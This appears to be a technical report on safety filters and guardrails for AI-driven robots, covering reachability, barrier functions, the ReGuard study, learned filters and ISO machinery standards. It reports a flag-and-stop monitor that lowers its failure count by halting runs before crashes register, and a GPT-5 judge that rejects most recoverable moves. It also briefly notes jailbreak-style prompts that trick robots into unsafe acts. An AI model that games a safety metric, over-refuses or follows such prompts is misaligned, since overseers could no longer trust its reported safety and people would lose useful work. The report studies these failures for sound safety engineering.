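School physics is enough to find the value function for one robot on a straight line, but finding it for a scene with a kettle, a robot arm and a moving person takes a general method.

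Reachability analysis, often called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability after the equation behind it, computes the value function by working backwards from failure. In discrete time it solves

V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a)) }

where f(s, a) is the state that follows when the robot takes action a in state s. The value of a state is either its present distance from failure or the best value the robot can reach from it in one step, whichever is smaller. The computer applies this rule to every state again and again until the values stop changing. The same calculation yields the fallback, which is the action with the highest next value.

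The computation needed grows very quickly with the number of variables. A car described by two coordinates and a heading has three variables, so a grid with 100 points for each has a million cells. An arm with seven joints has a position and a speed for each joint, which makes 14 variables and 10²⁸ cells. Including a mug or a hand would add more. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes this difficulty with high-dimensional systems as a general problem in building safety filters. The learned filters described below are attempts to avoid it.

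A control barrier function avoids the need to search the whole space. The engineer finds a function that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge, then limits how fast it may fall. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes the resulting filter as changing the proposed command as little as possible, and not at all when the command is already acceptable. For the braking robot, h can serve as the barrier function. Usually, h may shrink no faster than α × h per second, where α is a constant the engineer chooses. Close to the edge, h is small, so it may shrink only slowly.

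Let u be the commanded acceleration, negative for braking. From the formula for h, its rate of change is −v − (v/a)u. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

With a = 2 m/s² and α = 1 per second, a robot that reaches each of these distances at 1 m/s faces the following limits.

| Distance to the person | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 1.75 m | +1.5 m/s² |
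| 1.25 m | 1.00 m | 0 (it may keep its speed) |
| 0.75 m | 0.50 m | −1 m/s² (half braking) |
| 0.25 m | 0 m | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

The barrier filter begins to slow the robot at 1.25 m, while the switching filter waits until 26 cm and then brakes as hard as it can. A larger α makes the barrier filter wait longer. Oh and colleagues built a filter for assisted racing that blends into the driver's steering and braking, and compared it with one that takes over at the last moment. Their filter made driving safer than no assistance. It also intervened more smoothly than the last-moment filter and left the driver more in control. A smooth correction is also safer for a robot carrying boiling water, since a sudden stop can spill the water.

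Finding a barrier function for a complicated system can be as hard as solving the reachability problem. A third family of methods therefore keeps a backup manoeuvre ready, such as "brake and retract", and checks at each step that it would still work from the next state. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three versions of this method and compares the sets of states in which each one does not intervene. The quality of the manoeuvre limits the robot's freedom. A robot whose only backup is braking must keep a braking distance from everyone, even where it could easily go round them.

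### Refusal against recovery

Most guardrails for language models only detect and block. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a guardrail that also steers does better. The guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model with about a billion parameters. The team trained it to estimate the value function described above, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. For each possible answer, ReGuard estimates the system's smallest margin from failure if the system acts as safely as possible afterwards. If the estimate for the proposed answer is negative, ReGuard replaces that answer with the one that has the highest estimate.

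In the driving test, a simulated car travels at a constant 10 m/s along a track with two round obstacles, and it cannot brake. Every half second, or every 5 m, a language model reads a text description of the car's position and heading and the distance and angle to each obstacle, then chooses to steer left, right or straight on. A run succeeds if the car reaches the far end without hitting an obstacle or leaving the road.

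| Model steering the car | Reached the end | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal filter, given the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Model trained to copy the ideal filter's moves | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on an AI judge's opinion of each move | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, without training for the task | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, without training for the task | 31.7% | 68.2% |

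The gap between ReGuard and GPT-5 is large, but the comparison is uneven. ReGuard trained for 66 hours on this track and learned to reach the end as well as to avoid crashes. GPT-5 had only a prompt and its lowest thinking setting, and OpenAI has since replaced it. The comparison with the model that learned from an AI judge is fairer, because that model also trained for the task. The AI judge assessed each move from a text description, whereas ReGuard learned from what happened to the car. General knowledge does not seem to be enough to predict whether a move will end in a crash several steps later. When Pandya and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge individual moves, it rejected 94% of those that a good driver could still have recovered from.

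ReGuard's own monitor errs in the opposite direction. It approved 99% of the moves after which its fallback kept the car safe, but it also approved 44% of the moves after which the fallback failed. Pandya and colleagues interpret this as the guardrail overestimating its ability to recover. The 44% is the most worrying number in the paper, because the safeguard exists to prevent those failures.

#### Why flag-and-stop looked safe

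Pandya and colleagues then let three language models of increasing size drive, with a guardrail that stepped in only when its monitor predicted failure. One ReGuard model protected all three without retraining. For comparison, they built a monitor modeled on Llama Guard, a classifier that flags unsafe text for chatbots. They trained it on 200,000 examples labeled for whether the next step was a crash, and its only response to danger was to stop.

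The flag-and-stop guardrail had the lowest failure rate because stopping ended the simulation before the impending crash could be counted. Pandya and colleagues write that this lets the model "cheat". Cars with this guardrail reached the end no more often than cars without any guardrail, so the failure rate alone would mislead someone choosing between guardrails.

They also gave the flag-and-stop monitor a better fallback, the model that had learned to copy the ideal filter. Driving alone, that model reached the end in 81.9% of runs. As a fallback, it barely helped, because the monitor looked only one step ahead and triggered it too late. The car's turning circle has a radius of 12 m, so in the 5 m that one step covers, it can move sideways by only about 1 m. By the time the monitor predicts a crash on the next step, steering can no longer prevent it. This is the best evidence in the paper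 for designing the monitor and the fallback together. A monitor has to raise the alarm while its particular fallback can still work, which requires some estimate of what that fallback can do.

The test is biased, though. The car could not brake, so the experiment could not show whether steering beats braking when both are available. Pandya and colleagues say they chose driving because control engineers have long used it as a standard test, and they say they are not proposing that language models should drive cars.

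#### Shopping and advice

In a second test, the agent has a shopping cart that exceeds a $50 budget and can remove at most five items before checkout. ReGuard got the total under budget for seven of eight starting carts, and GPT-4o did equally well with no special training. Three smaller models succeeded on four or five carts, but a gap of two or three carts is weak evidence. The test still illustrates the principle, because a model that removes cheap items first makes no forbidden move but runs out of removals with the expensive ones left in the cart. It also suggests that a general model can recover well where web text covers the task well, as it does for shopping and probably does not for avoiding obstacles at 10 m/s.

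In the last test, ReGuard acted as a passenger, giving advice in sentences to a simulated driver played by another language model. It received the correct steering move in advance, so the test measured only how well it persuaded the driver. An ordinary driver listened normally, while a stubborn one did the opposite of the advice unless it sounded urgent. When ReGuard gave advice only at dangerous moments, the ordinary driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2% and the stubborn driver's from 26.4% to 41.6%. For the stubborn driver, ReGuard learned to stress the danger and put the recommended move in capitals. Of the three tests, this one is the least like controlling a robot arm, but a robot that warns people to leave a room full of chlorine gas would need the same skill.

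None of these tests put time pressure on the guardrail itself. The simulated car moves only after the model has finished its answer, and the text states every distance exactly. ReGuard also needs a simulator that can report failures during training, works for one fixed definition of failure, and has no formal guarantee.

### Learning the filter from camera images

Many household accidents are hard to define with a formula. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter meant to stop a robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag. Nobody can write a formula for how close the bag is to spilling, and the camera can't see how the sweets lie inside. The method learns to estimate both from recordings.

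1. The researchers record camera images and robot commands, including runs that go wrong.
2. They train a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change after a command. It works on a compressed numerical version of the images.
3. They label the images that show a failure and train a classifier on them. Its output takes the place of the distance ℓ.
4. They solve the reachability equation approximately inside the world model's predictions, so the robot does not have to cause more spills to learn from them. This gives a value function and a fallback.
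5. At run time, the filter predicts the result of each proposed command and substitutes the fallback when the value drops below a threshold.

The first test measured how much accuracy is lost through learning, using a simulated car whose safe set a computer can calculate exactly. The filter that learned from images avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting positions where the exact solution does. A learned filter given the car's true position avoided it from 246.

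In a second simulation, an arm picks up a green block wedged between two red ones. It may touch and tilt the red blocks but must not knock them over. In one run, the classifier detects a failure at step 28, when the blocks have fallen, but the value function turns negative at step 14, when they have only begun to tip. The learned filter had thus identified the point of no return from images, halfway through the run. Over 50 runs, the filter cut the share of runs in which a red block fell from 36% to 20%, and the arm still finished the job every time it avoided a fall. An alternative that estimated the risk of failure reduced the share to 22%, but only at a setting so cautious that the arm failed to finish in 70% of runs.

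The test on a real arm used an open bag of Skittles and a filter running 15 times a second. The filter was trained on 1,000 runs of random motion, 150 careful lifts and 150 spills. When a person steered the arm by remote control and yanked the bag up by its closed end, the filter overrode the pull. It only slowed a side-to-side movement, and it did not intervene when the arm held the bag near the opening.

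Nakamura and colleagues then used the same filter on a robot policy that had wrongly learned to lift the bag by its closed end. Without the filter, the policy spilled sweets in 73.4% of its 15 runs, often losing most of the bag's contents. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 26.4% of runs, and in three of those four runs only one sweet fell out. A policy that already lifted the bag properly behaved the same with and without the filter. Fifteen runs is a small sample, but the drop in severity is unlikely to be due to chance.

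The filter also worked with bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with bags of plain and peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer and move differently. With the plain M&Ms, it started to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. The M&M bags probably looked similar enough to the Skittles bag for the image encoder to handle, but the world model had learned how only one kind of bag moves.

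### Filters that take the constraint in words

A filter for spilled sweets does not protect a fragile vase, so developers would have to define and train a new filter for each hazard, even though the VLA underneath can take on a new task from a sentence. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained one filter that receives the constraint as text, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". It uses the vision-language half of a VLA, Physical Intelligence's π₀.₅, to turn the images, the sentence and the position and angle of the robot's gripper into numbers. Two small networks then estimate the value of the proposed command and produce a fallback.

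The tests ran in simulation with hand-written controllers that ignore the constraint. One moves a block to a goal, another wipes a dirty table, and a third stacks coloured blocks without regard to the required order. The results are averages over 50 scenes per task.

| Measure | No filter | Filter given exact positions | Filter using camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: runs with a forbidden collision | 76% | 46% | 46% |
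| Moving a block: runs completed | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wiping: runs with a forbidden collision | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Wiping: dirt removed | 62% | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| Stacking three blocks: order respected | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| Stacking four blocks: order respected | 0% | 94% | 64% |

The stacking results are good. On the collision tasks, the filter let the arm hit something forbidden in about half of the runs or more, and it ruined performance on the wiping task. Poor vision explains only part of this, since giving the filter exact positions helped little on the block-moving task. The filter does respond to the sentence. When only one of two objects was forbidden, the arm touched the permitted object in 74% of runs and the forbidden one in 26%. With objects new to the filter, those figures were 60% and 52%, so most of the difference disappeared.

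The speed is more encouraging. The controllers ran at 20 commands a second, allowing 50 ms per decision, and each check took about 43 ms. Turning the images and text into numbers took about 42 ms of that, and the two small networks took less than 1 ms. But the main experiments used a gentler intervention rule, which compares up to 200 candidate commands and picks the safe one closest to the original. That took about 220 ms, and the simulator paused until it finished. Tabbara and colleagues found that using the fallback directly, which fits within the 50 ms limit, gave similar safety on most tasks but often completed fewer of them.

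The filter also ran on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip. A robot would have to carry a slower chip or send its images over a network. Even so, 43 ms is far less than the three seconds the large VLM judge needed in *HazardArena*. A filter can take a sentence into account at nearly the speed of the control loop, but for now its verdicts are too often wrong.

### What the filter has to be given

The mathematical guarantee of safety holds only under stated conditions. Hsu and colleagues compare these to the operating conditions that self-driving companies set for their cars, such as certain roads or weather, and say that critics who accuse the field of promising absolute safety misunderstand it. For a household robot, the conditions are a usable model of what will happen next, a definition of failure, and sensors that detect the hazard.

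The filter relies on a model of what happens next, and errors in that model can make it too cautious or too permissive. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the simulated car's world model on data without right turns, the filter classed states as lost if only a right turn could save the car. With the M&Ms, a similar gap in the training data let a spill through. The remedy is to include failures in the training data. These are easy to collect for spilled sweets, but for scalds a developer would have to use a dummy hand and hope that it moves enough like a real one.

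People are the hardest thing to model. Even with a latency of 0.05 s, the kettle robot had to detect a hand moving at 1 m/s from 55 cm away, and a hand moving at 2 m/s from 1.1 m away. A robust filter, as Hsu and colleagues use the term, guarantees safety against the fastest hand its designer considers possible. A probabilistic filter allows a small chance of failure so that the robot can pour more often. Hsu and colleagues consider the probabilistic approach suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where an occasional bump is tolerable. Pouring boiling water over a child's hand is not tolerable, but a robust filter against it would prevent the robot from pouring in most occupied kitchens.

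A safety filter needs a definition of failure. For collisions, this is a distance, but for spills, somebody has to label images. For everything else, one option is to have a general-purpose vision-language model do the labelling. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven of these models on 500 images, half of them showing a violation. The most accurate overall, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, caught 56.4% of the violations and correctly passed 95.2% of the harmless scenes. Two open models passed every scene, including the violations. Another caught 85.6% of violations but also flagged nearly two thirds of the harmless scenes. The test used single images, mostly of familiar situations such as a wine bottle or milk box that the arm has knocked or touched. A filter trained on such labels would inherit their errors.

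A filter also does not help with a hazard that nobody has defined. It could forbid the state "baby holds knife" only if someone had written that state down first, and the judges that check requests before the robot moves are better able to identify such a hazard.

A filter needs sensors that can detect the hazard. The image-based filter of Tabbara and colleagues did badly on collisions mainly because it lacked depth information. When the arm overlapped an obstacle in the image, the filter could not determine whether the arm was touching the obstacle or passing in front of it. The fallback sometimes moved the arm out of the camera's view, which left the filter with little information about the arm's position. *Physical AI* accordingly requires a filter to have fresh estimates of the state, with justified bounds on their uncertainty, and a fallback command in case the calculation fails.

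Even a good camera can miss some hazards. Water at 20 °C and water at 90 °C can look the same in a closed kettle, so the filter needs a thermometer or a record of when the kettle last boiled. The arm and the kettle can also hide the space behind the mug. Hsu and colleagues describe how a filter can, in principle, handle missing information by tracking every state that fits the sensor readings and accepting a command only if it is safe in all of them. For the kettle, that means pausing the pour whenever the robot's arm blocks the view, or fitting another camera above the mug.

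## The case for limiting speed, force and distance

A safety filter depends on a model of what will happen next, and a gap in that model let the M&Ms spill. Factory safety engineers try to avoid this dependence. They assume that the controller will sometimes give a wrong command and design the machine so that a wrong or late command does little harm. A slow robot can stop within centimetres, and a weak one can bump into someone without injuring them. A robot that is far enough away can stop before it reaches anyone, even if the decision to stop comes late. These limits give the same protection whether the commands come from a fixed program, a VLA, or a VLA that an attacker has taken over.

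The approach grew out of fatal accidents. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes how a one-ton transfer vehicle killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant in 1979 while he was fetching parts by hand from a storage rack. Kenji Urada died at a Japanese plant in 1981 after climbing over a fence that would have cut the robot's power if he had unhooked it. In 1984, an American worker bypassed a similar safety gate to clear up scrap metal, and was crushed by the back end of the robot, which he apparently thought was safe.

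A fence protects people only if they stay outside it, and a household robot has to work next to people. Engineers have since developed limits that apply while somebody is nearby. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). The first part covers the robot itself, and the second covers the finished installation, including the tool and the load. Neither part still uses the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can safely work beside an arm depends on what it is doing and holding.

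### Three ways to stop

The standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the power.

- **Category 0:** the safety circuit cuts power to the motors at once. Mechanical brakes stop the arm, which may leave its planned path as it slows.
- **Category 1:** the motors bring the arm to a controlled stop, and then the circuit cuts the power.
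- **Category 2:** the motors bring the arm to a controlled stop and stay powered, so they hold it in position.

Category 2 is the hold that earlier sections described as a fallback. A monitoring circuit usually checks that the arm is standing still and cuts the power if it moves. An emergency stop button must trigger category 0 or 1, since the person may be pressing it because the controller has failed. A two-legged robot can fall over when it loses power. None of the three categories includes returning a tilted kettle to upright.

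The first part of ISO 10218 also covers functions that keep a robot slow enough to always stop within a set time or distance. A robot that brakes at 2 m/s², for example, can move at no more than 0.63 m/s if it must stop within 10 cm. The robot's maker must measure stopping times and distances by a prescribed method, so an engineer can design around tested numbers. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2011 edition required only a few safety functions, while the 2025 edition requires more than 20.

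### Contact that does not injure

Power and force limiting allows a robot to touch people but limits how hard. The limits depend on the kind of contact. In a transient contact, the robot bumps a hand that can move away. In a quasi-static contact, the robot traps the hand against something, such as a worktop, and can keep pressing. Trapping is usually worse, so a designer has to look for places where the arm could trap somebody as well as places where it could hit them.

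ISO now has a separate class, Class I, for robots too weak to do much harm. According to *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), a Class I robot's moving parts weigh 10 kg or less, its tool moves at 250 mm/s or less, and its force is 50 N or less, roughly the weight of 5 kg. The robot must be physically unable to exceed these values, so a strong arm with a software speed limit does not qualify. Researchers at the University of Mainz found that pain began above 50 N in every part of the body they studied. Over 0.5 cm², the smallest area the standard considers, 50 N gives a pressure of 100 N/cm², which is also below the onset of pain.

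Limits this low make a wrong decision less harmful. A 10 kg arm moving at 0.25 m/s has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy, while a 60 kg humanoid walking at 1 m/s has 30 joules. Braking at 2 m/s², the arm stops in under 2 cm. If its VLA drove it straight at somebody and no safeguard detected it, the arm would give them a push.

Few household robots could be built this way. Ferraro and colleagues note that the weight of a moving base counts towards the 10 kg, so most mobile robots fall into Class II. The consultancy IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of industrial robots to be in Class II too. Engineers can still limit a Class II robot's force, but they rely on its sensors and controller to enforce the limit and need to check the result. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) describes checking it with a measuring device whose springs and padding imitate the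 body part the robot might hit.

The pain limits also assume that the robot touches people with something blunt. The tip of a kitchen knife may press on 0.01 cm², where the same 50 N gives 5,000 N/cm². Similarly, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of the second part of ISO 10218, compares a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues. The bolt is the more dangerous load, although the robot needs less force to move it. A full kettle is also dangerous even when the robot needs little force to move it.

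### Keeping far enough away

If contact could injure somebody, the robot has to stop before they meet. Speed and separation monitoring measures the distance between the person and the robot and slows or stops the robot when the distance gets too short. ISO defined this protective separation distance in 2016, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, as the shortest permissible distance between a hazardous moving part of the robot and a person. For constant speeds and steady braking, the formula is

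S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + v_r²/(2a) + C + Z_d + Z_r

- v_h(T_r + T_s) is how far the person walks, at speed v_h, while the system reacts (T_r) and the robot brakes (T_s).
- v_r T_r is how far the robot travels, at speed v_r, before it starts to brake.
- v_r²/(2a) is the robot's braking distance at deceleration a.
- C is how far a part of the body can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
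- Z_d allows for error in the person's measured position.
- Z_r allows for error in the robot's own position.

The first three terms extend the stopping formula from the start of the report to a person who is also moving. The full version in ISO/TS 15066 uses integrals because the speeds of the robot and the person can both change while the robot brakes. In the 2025 standard, the formula is in Annex L of the second part, and clause 5.14.5 sets the requirements for using it. Annex L is normative, so anyone claiming to follow the standard must apply it. The limits on force and pressure are in Annex M, which the table of contents labels informative, so it is guidance.

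Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s, a standard walking speed in these calculations, while the robot moves towards them at 1 m/s. If the system needs 0.1 s to decide and the robot then brakes at 2 m/s², braking takes 0.5 s and the robot stops after 0.6 s. In that time the person covers 0.96 m. The robot covers 0.10 m before it brakes and 0.25 m while braking, so the gap between them shrinks by 1.31 m.

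If the decision takes 2 s, the person covers 1.6 m/s × 2.5 s = 4.0 m. The robot covers 2.0 m during the decision and 0.25 m while stopping. The gap between them shrinks by 6.25 m, more than the length of most kitchens. The table gives the same sum for other robot speeds, without the three margins.

| Robot's speed | Distance with a 0.1 s decision | Distance with a 2 s decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.40 m | 3.92 m |
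| 0.5 m/s | 0.67 m | 4.66 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.31 m | 6.25 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.96 m | 9.80 m |

For a light curtain, a row of light beams that detects objects crossing it, a related standard sets the margin C at 8 × (d − 14) mm, where d is the size of the smallest object the curtain can detect. A curtain that can detect 30 mm objects therefore adds 128 mm. Adding this and 5 cm for each of the two position errors increases the 1.31 m to about 1.54 m.

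#### A VLM judge as the trigger

The right-hand column is the machinery engineers' strongest argument against using a VLM judge to trigger the stop. The large judge in *HazardArena* took about three seconds to answer, which would raise the distance for the 1 m/s robot to 8.85 m. The robot would then have to stand still whenever anybody was in the room, so the judge's understanding of the scene would make no difference.

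Slowing the robot down isn't enough if each decision takes two seconds. Even at 0.25 m/s, the robot needs almost 4 m of clearance, because a person walks 3.2 m before the judge decides. With a 0.1 s decision, the same robot needs 40 cm. A simple laser scanner can react in roughly that time. It can't tell a child from a chair, but it doesn't need to because the robot stops for both.

#### Slowing down before stopping

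A robot that only ran at full speed or stopped would waste a lot of time, so most installations slow it in stages. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement with a laser scanner and two zones. The robot stops when somebody enters the inner zone and runs at normal speed when the outer zone is clear. When somebody is in the outer zone, the robot's speed rises linearly with the person's distance. If the zones ended at 1.6 m and 3.6 m, a robot with a person 2.6 m away would run at half speed. The paper proposes tracking where workers stand, redrawing the zones to suit, and comparing the result on cost, floor space and cycle time.

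This arrangement is a safety filter with braking as its only fallback, and a better model of the person would let the robot stop less often. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) attributes many unnecessary halts to the assumption that people move at constant speed. Its filter uses the person's acceleration to predict how close person and robot will get during a worst-case stop. Of two versions tested in simulation and on a real arm, the better one mainly adjusted the robot's speed, and its average deviation from the planned path was 63% smaller than the other's. That figure doesn't measure how many halts either version avoids. Using acceleration also means relying on an estimate of how somebody is about to move, and much of the machinery approach's strength comes from not needing one.

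### Why a safety function needs a guaranteed time and failure rate

The separation distance is only safe if it is calculated from the longest possible T_r and T_s, not from averages. If a system usually responds in 0.1 s but sometimes takes 2 s, a distance based on 0.1 s will sometimes be almost 5 m too short.

The failure rate matters for a similar reason. A safety function is part of the control system whose failure could directly put somebody at risk, such as stopping the robot when a person crosses a light curtain. Engineers grade these functions by performance level, from a (weakest) to e (strongest), based largely on the chance of a dangerous failure per hour. Ferraro and colleagues explain that the 2011 edition required level d and a design in which a single fault does not disable the function. The 2025 edition also accepts a simpler design for Class II robots if its dangerous failures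 occur less than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, or less than once in about 260 years of continuous running. Class I robots need only level b because they can do less harm.

Engineers can calculate the rate of dangerous failures for a relay or a laser scanner from the known failure rates of its components. They cannot do this for a large model, because it usually fails by misreading a scene while all its hardware works, so the rate has to be measured. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, a developer would need about 6.8 million hours without a dangerous failure. A thousand robots running day and night could do that in nine months, but the developer would have to start the count again each time they retrained the model.

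Current judges are far from meeting this limit. The judge in *HazardArena* missed 23% of unsafe cases. If a robot met only one dangerous situation every 1,000 hours, that judge would miss 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ situations an hour, about 500 times the limit. The comparison is loose, because the limit counts faults in safety equipment and the judge missed these cases while working as built, but a person next to the robot faces the same danger either way.

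The response time of a large model is easier to bound. It varies with the length of the answer and the load on the hardware and network, but a timer can stop the robot if no answer arrives within, for example, two seconds. The designer can then use two seconds as the worst case and accept the 6.25 m that comes with it. The timer doesn't help if the model answers in time but is wrong.

Adding a conventional safety system after a VLM judge doesn't help either, because a chain that relies on the judge to trigger the brakes can't have a better rating than the judge. Ferraro and colleagues find, for example, that a stop function made of a robot stop at level b and a gripper stop at level c in series reaches level b at most. If the judge instead works independently alongside a rated scanner, the scanner keeps its own rating, and the judge can request additional stops.

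Learned components can also be part of the system that stops the robot. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a humanoid behind a light curtain. The curtain and its controller use parts that can meet the highest safety levels, but the robot's stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride when the signal arrives. The researchers could only use the worst stopping time they had measured, and they do not claim that the complete robot meets a certified safety level. Because the robot can also walk toward the curtain, they restricted its route and speed.

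Standards bodies are working on rules for AI in this role. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes AI inside a safety function from a conventional safety function that guards equipment controlled by AI. Machinery engineers would choose the second arrangement for a VLA. The 2024 document is a technical report that gives guidance, while a planned specification, TS 22440, will set requirements for both arrangements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN. ISO/IEC closed the vote on the committee draft of the specification's third part, a set of examples, in April 2026.

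An engineer who wants to use AI inside a safety function can therefore work from the guidance, but the specification written for this purpose was still a draft this spring. The best candidate would probably be a small network with one job, such as detecting people in a depth image. Unlike a general-purpose VLM, it does the same amount of computing for every image, so its response time hardly varies, and it has only one job for its developer to test.

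### The cost in speed and usefulness

A robot moving at 0.25 m/s takes 20 s to carry a mug 5 m, compared with 5 s at 1 m/s. Someone waiting for tea might accept the delay, but a robot that tidies a whole house at a quarter of the speed gets a quarter as much done. Machinery engineers usually accept this loss because it gives them a limit they can verify.

Distance limits restrict a robot more in a small room, because the person who wants the tea is often next to the mug. With a 0.1 s decision and the margins above, the robot can move at only about 0.12 m/s when a person is half a metre away, and it has to stand still at 39 cm, so it could never hand anybody a cup. A practical robot would have to keep its distance while moving fast and switch to force limiting near people, so its arm would need to be weak enough, or its force control reliable enough, for contact to be safe.

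The formula's numbers also come from factories, where ISO assumes that the people nearby are working adults. A child running at 3 m/s would cover 1.8 m in the 0.6 s the first robot takes to decide and brake, which would increase the required distance from 1.31 m to 2.15 m. A designer can use the higher speed, but the robot will then stop even more often for adults who are walking past.

ISO 10218 does not cover household robots. It excludes consumer products, service robots and places open to the public, as well as inherently dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* is a closer fit because it covers personal robots and physical contact with people. In June 2026, its revised edition, meant to replace the one from 2014, was a final draft awaiting approval. Engineers can still use the formula for a home robot, and ISO noted in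 2016 that the principles could be useful outside industry, but engineers would have to choose the speeds and margins themselves.

### Harm that does not depend on the motion

While a robot pours hot water from a kettle, its arm hardly moves and pushes against nothing. The arm meets any reasonable limit on speed or force and counts as almost harmless under the separation formula, but the water can scald a hand that the arm never touches. An engineer can fix this case by treating the water as part of the hazard. The light-curtain standard assumes that a reaching hand moves at 2 m/s, so the robot would have to start righting the kettle when anything came within the 1.1 m worked out earlier. A simple sensor could enforce that zone without recognising a hand. But the engineer has to know that the robot is holding hot water, and accept that it can pour only when nobody is within arm's reach.

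Limits on speed, force and distance can't prevent most hazards that come from the meaning of an action, such as handing a knife to a baby or pouring descaler into bleach. Nor can they prevent a robot from giving somebody the wrong medicine. The robot has to come close and put something in the person's hand, just as it would with the right medicine, and even the slowest, weakest arm that ISO recognises could do that.

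## The case for combining slow judgement with fast enforcement

A limit on speed or force can't stop a robot from handing somebody the wrong medicine, and a VLM judge that might notice the mistake needs seconds to answer. Supporters of layered safeguards would use both, with the slow judge deciding which actions would be dangerous in a particular room and a fast component keeping the robot from taking them.

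In the kettle example, a slow model could work out, while the kettle is still on its base, that the water has just boiled and that somebody is standing near the worktop. It would then switch on the 1.1 m keep-clear zone around the mug, which a simple sensor can enforce during the pour. This works only if the slow model's judgement is expressed as something the fast component can measure, such as a distance, and stays true until the next judgement arrives.

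### Two gates between the model and the motors

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, sets out a full design and distinguishes three kinds of safety. Action safety covers physical limits such as collisions, joint limits and force. Decision safety covers whether an action makes sense in context. Human-centred safety covers whether the people nearby can predict the robot and trust it.

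A monitoring layer checks the robot's perception, plans and commands for all three, and can use extra sensors to verify what the main camera reports. It sends risk estimates to the two gates. The decision gate can block a plan, request a new one, or ask the user what they meant. The action gate corrects individual commands, and every command must pass through it to reach the motors, whatever produced it.

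The argument for separate parts is that safety filters and language models fail in different places. A single model trained to do everything would have few examples of catastrophic failures, the cases that matter most, because they are rare in real-world data. Developers can also test and replace a separate module without retraining the rest.

The paper reports no experiments. It makes a good case that single safeguards have gaps, but that doesn't prove that combining them closes those gaps. Calling the combination "necessary" is a strong claim, since nobody has yet tested the design as a whole.

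*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026, *Science Robotics*) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that AI-enabled robots need layered guardrails that take context into account because people can trick them into unsafe actions. The author list includes people who have argued for quite different safeguards, among them Barez, who wants zones that a robot's arms cannot enter, and several of the researchers behind RoboGuard, which checks plans. Layers help against these attacks because a deceptive prompt, such as the story about the film villain, works on the components that read it, and an action gate can be built to receive only positions and commands.

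### Keeping every way out open while a slow model thinks

A layered design must also specify what the robot does in the seconds before the slow judgement arrives. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for robots that can't stand still while they wait, such as drones. The language models it used are long out of date, but the method doesn't depend on those particular models.

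In one example, a delivery drone's landing pad is covered in burning debris. The flight software works perfectly, but it would land the drone in the fire. The method is called AESOP, after the author of the fable about the tortoise and the hare.

1. Before deployment, the designers collect observations from times when the robot worked well. An embedding model turns each one into a list of numbers, eᵢ, so that similar situations get similar lists.
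2. During operation, the robot converts each new observation into a list eₜ in the same way and looks for the closest match. The anomaly score is s = −max over i of (eᵢ · eₜ) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖eₜ‖), which is −1 for a perfect match and rises as the scene becomes less familiar.
3. If the score passes a threshold, the system raises an alarm. The designers set the threshold so that a chosen share of the robot's own ordinary observations, such as 95%, fall below it.
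4. An alarm starts the slow stage. A vision-language model describes the scene in words, and a language model decides whether to carry on or which of several prepared recoveries to use, such as landing in a nearby field.
5. In the meantime, the planner allows only motions that keep the original goal and all the recoveries reachable until the answer arrives. It assumes that this takes at most K time steps, a limit the designers estimate from field tests and keep stable by making the model answer in a fixed format.

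The planner must keep a safe way out open while the model decides. Suppose a drone is 40 m above a landing pad and sees smoke. The model may take up to 10 s to judge whether the smoke is harmless, and the drone must stay at least 15 m up to climb away safely from a fire. It can therefore descend 25 m while it waits, so the planner limits its descent to 2.5 m/s. The drone lands a little late if the model decides the smoke is harmless, but still has room to leave if the pad is on fire.

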